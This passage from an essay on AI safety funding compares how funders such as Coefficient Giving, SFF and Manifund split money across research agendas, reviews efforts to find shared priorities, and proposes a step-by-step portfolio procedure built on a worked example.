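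Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which is known for its work on controlling models that may be misaligned. It also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. That grant and the $160 million for Resolution suggest that the funder is now more willing to back theoretical and rigorous approaches than its 2025 call implied, but a few large grants are weak evidence of a general change.

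A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the main investigator. This makes it easier to fund an idea that most experts would rate poorly, provided one grantmaker believes in it and a colleague agrees. The funder also has a team, led by Claire Zabel, that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while teams organised by theme hedge across different dates. This applies something like worldview diversification to a question of fact. The practical case for a separate team is that planning for a very short timeline is specialised work, and staff who divide their time across all the possible dates may never get round to it.

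### Several recommenders and one pot of money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, handles disagreement more formally, through what it calls the S-process. Several recommenders each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do as the grant grows. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give away small sums, each to the applicant they think would do the most good with it, given what that applicant has already received. The funders decide how much influence each recommender gets and make the final decisions.

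An applicant can therefore get money because one recommender is enthusiastic, even if the others are not. In the worked example, if three recommenders had equal budgets and one believed in each of Easy, Middle and Hard, each agenda would get a third of the money, as it would with equal shares under worldview diversification. A committee that averaged their estimates first would give about 61% of the same total to oversight, 24% to theory and 15% to training.

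The process therefore disadvantages believers in Middle just as equal shares do. SFF can partly correct this by giving some recommenders more influence, but someone must again judge how credible those recommenders are.

The table uses figures from *AI safety funder bulletin* for three funders' AI safety grants in 2025. The bulletin's estimate for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own $351 million because it counts public grants from two funds, while the funder's figure covers only technical, security and fieldbuilding work.

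| Funder | Total | Grants | Average grant | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | Specialist staff |
| SFF | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | Recommenders, through the S-process |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | Individual regrantors, independently |

SFF closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce recommendations between September and November. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, uses the same process but aims for four rounds a year, with about $20 million expected in 2026. Frequent rounds matter to a funder that plans to revise its portfolio as evidence comes in, since with an annual round it can do so only once a year.

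These funders are also only partly independent of each other. Lightcone Commons gets its initial money from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, among others, and Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Separate decision-makers can still use the same donors' money to back different worldviews, but if one donor withdrew, several apparently separate sources of support could shrink at once.

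The UK's Alignment Project awarded grants through an open competition, which can find researchers whom a foundation's staff would never meet. About 7% of applications succeeded, and the average grant was at most £450,000. But a repeat in 2026 looked unlikely, so the government had no scheduled opportunity to move money between agendas once the first results arrived. SFF and Coefficient Giving can do so with their next grants.

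### Missing figures by agenda

It is hard to tell from these totals how much money each agenda gets. Coefficient Giving's announcement breaks its spending down by year and names some large grantees. A grant to an organisation such as Redwood can cover several agendas, and the researchers may switch between them during the grant. Arb Research's catalogue has the best available count of people, but it is rough.

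Without these figures, a funder cannot tell how far diminishing returns have reduced the value of its next grant. In the example, the first unit of oversight removes 6 points under Middle and the fourth removes 1.6. A funder that knows oversight is valuable but not how much others already spend on it could misjudge the value of a grant by a factor of almost four.

Labs' internal spending is even harder to see. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists training as one part of its alignment team's work and evaluation and oversight as the other, but doesn't say how many people work on each. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate computing power, so that the public can follow the pace of AI development, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. If labs also broke down their safety computing and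 staff by research agenda, outside funders could use the figures to avoid paying for work that companies will do anyway.

### Two searches for common ground

Researchers have also looked for priorities that people with different views can share. This is an informal way to search for a core, and it needs no numbers.

The first Singapore Consensus came from a meeting of about a hundred researchers, company staff and officials in April 2025. It sorted safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Participants paid particular attention to work that rival companies and countries would all gain from sharing. That is a good test for international cooperation, but it differs from belief dominance because an agenda can be valuable under every worldview and still be too commercially sensitive to share. The three categories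 cover almost every agenda a funder might consider, so they rule out very little.

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by three members of the *AI 2027* team, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual change. The two sides had disagreed publicly, but some of the writers had attended a two-day workshop that July to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

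They agreed that alignment was unsolved and that research on it deserved investment. Their examples were:

- keeping models' written reasoning informative enough to monitor;
- interpretability;
- scalable oversight;
- the science of how models generalise from their training.

The two sides also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not rely on alignment as the last line of defence. This agreement carries more weight than agreement within one camp, because the two sides reached it from accounts of AI that conflict on most other points.

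Nobody wrote on behalf of people who think present methods are nearly enough, or of Yudkowsky, Soares and others who expect every current approach to fail. Leaving beliefs off the list can only make agreement easier to find. A more optimistic participant might have asked why a philanthropist should pay for any of this work when labs already do, and a more pessimistic one might have preferred to spend the money on slowing AI development.

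The agreement also concerns the period before "strong AGI" (Asterisk's term for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can). After that point, the *AI 2027* team considers alignment extremely important, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as one helpful measure among several. The two sides could therefore support the same four research areas but want to spend very different amounts on them.

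Even complete agreement that an agenda reduces risk would not make it core. Suppose the first unit of theory in the worked example removed 0.1 points under Easy instead of none. Believers in all three worldviews could then sign a statement that theory helps. But the best portfolio under Easy would still be (3, 1, 0), which includes no theory, because the same money would remove more risk elsewhere. Finding a core requires asking each side what it would give up to pay for the shared priority, and neither exercise included that question.

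The value of a shared priority can also change quickly. A year after the joint essay, Lindsey worried that models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking. Two funders who still agree that monitoring matters could respond differently, one by spending more to keep written reasoning informative and the other by moving to methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

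The essay's most useful proposal for a funder may be a modest one near the end. The essay describes work then under way on measurements that would help show in advance which of its two futures was coming. If both sides accepted a measurement beforehand, each would find it harder to interpret the result as support for its own view.

### A procedure for a funder

A funder could combine the useful parts of these practices with the formal methods. The steps below assume that everyone involved wants to prevent the same catastrophe.

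1. **List the portfolios.** Decide whether money, staff or researchers are scarcest, and write down a dozen or so complete ways to divide that resource. Include one that leaves some of it unspent, and one that reflects each worldview's favourite. A lab should include at least one portfolio in which it slows its own frontier development.

2. **List the worldviews.** Ask people who hold each one to describe it in their own words, then ask all of them what is missing. Set the minimum credibility for inclusion now, before anyone knows which agendas it would protect. Proposals from people who reject probabilities of catastrophe may need a separate budget.

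3. **Estimate effects under each worldview.** Have experts assume that a given worldview is right, state the risk without the funding, and estimate how much each whole portfolio would lower it. They should show the smaller judgements behind each figure, including the chance that developers would adopt the results, and subtract what others would achieve anyway. No survey has collected estimates of this kind, and the missing figures on spending by agenda make the subtraction largely guesswork.

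4. **Have the experts exchange evidence and estimate again.** Their earlier agreement may not survive this step.

5. **Remove the dominated portfolios and find the core.** Repeat the calculation with the estimates moved up and down by plausible errors. Since nobody knows how large experts' errors are on questions about superhuman AI, a funder should keep any portfolio that loses only narrowly.

6. **Choose among the rest.** Calculate averages over the whole range of weights that the funder's advisers can defend, and look at the regrets alongside them. The written decision should say which worldview loses most from it and why the funder accepts that.

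7. **Revisit the borderline investments.** Find the judgement that would change each decision, such as whether interpretability tools catch deception that other tests miss. Pay for research on it if an answer could arrive in time, and agree beforehand what result would move how much money.

In the worked example, one unit of oversight and one of theory were core once each worldview got at least 20% of the weight. The funder could commit those two units immediately and hold back the other two until a study is done. If the study ruled out Easy, all four portfolios that survive under Middle and Hard would still be available.

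If the study ruled out Hard instead, only one of the four surviving portfolios, (1, 2, 1), would still be possible, because the other three contain no theory. The early grant to theory would in hindsight have been a small mistake. Even if Easy turned out to be right, the funder could still reach (2, 1, 1), which removes 0.64 points less than the best portfolio. A funder with real estimates could do the same calculation before making its first grant, and hold back less money if waiting would leave researchers without jobs.
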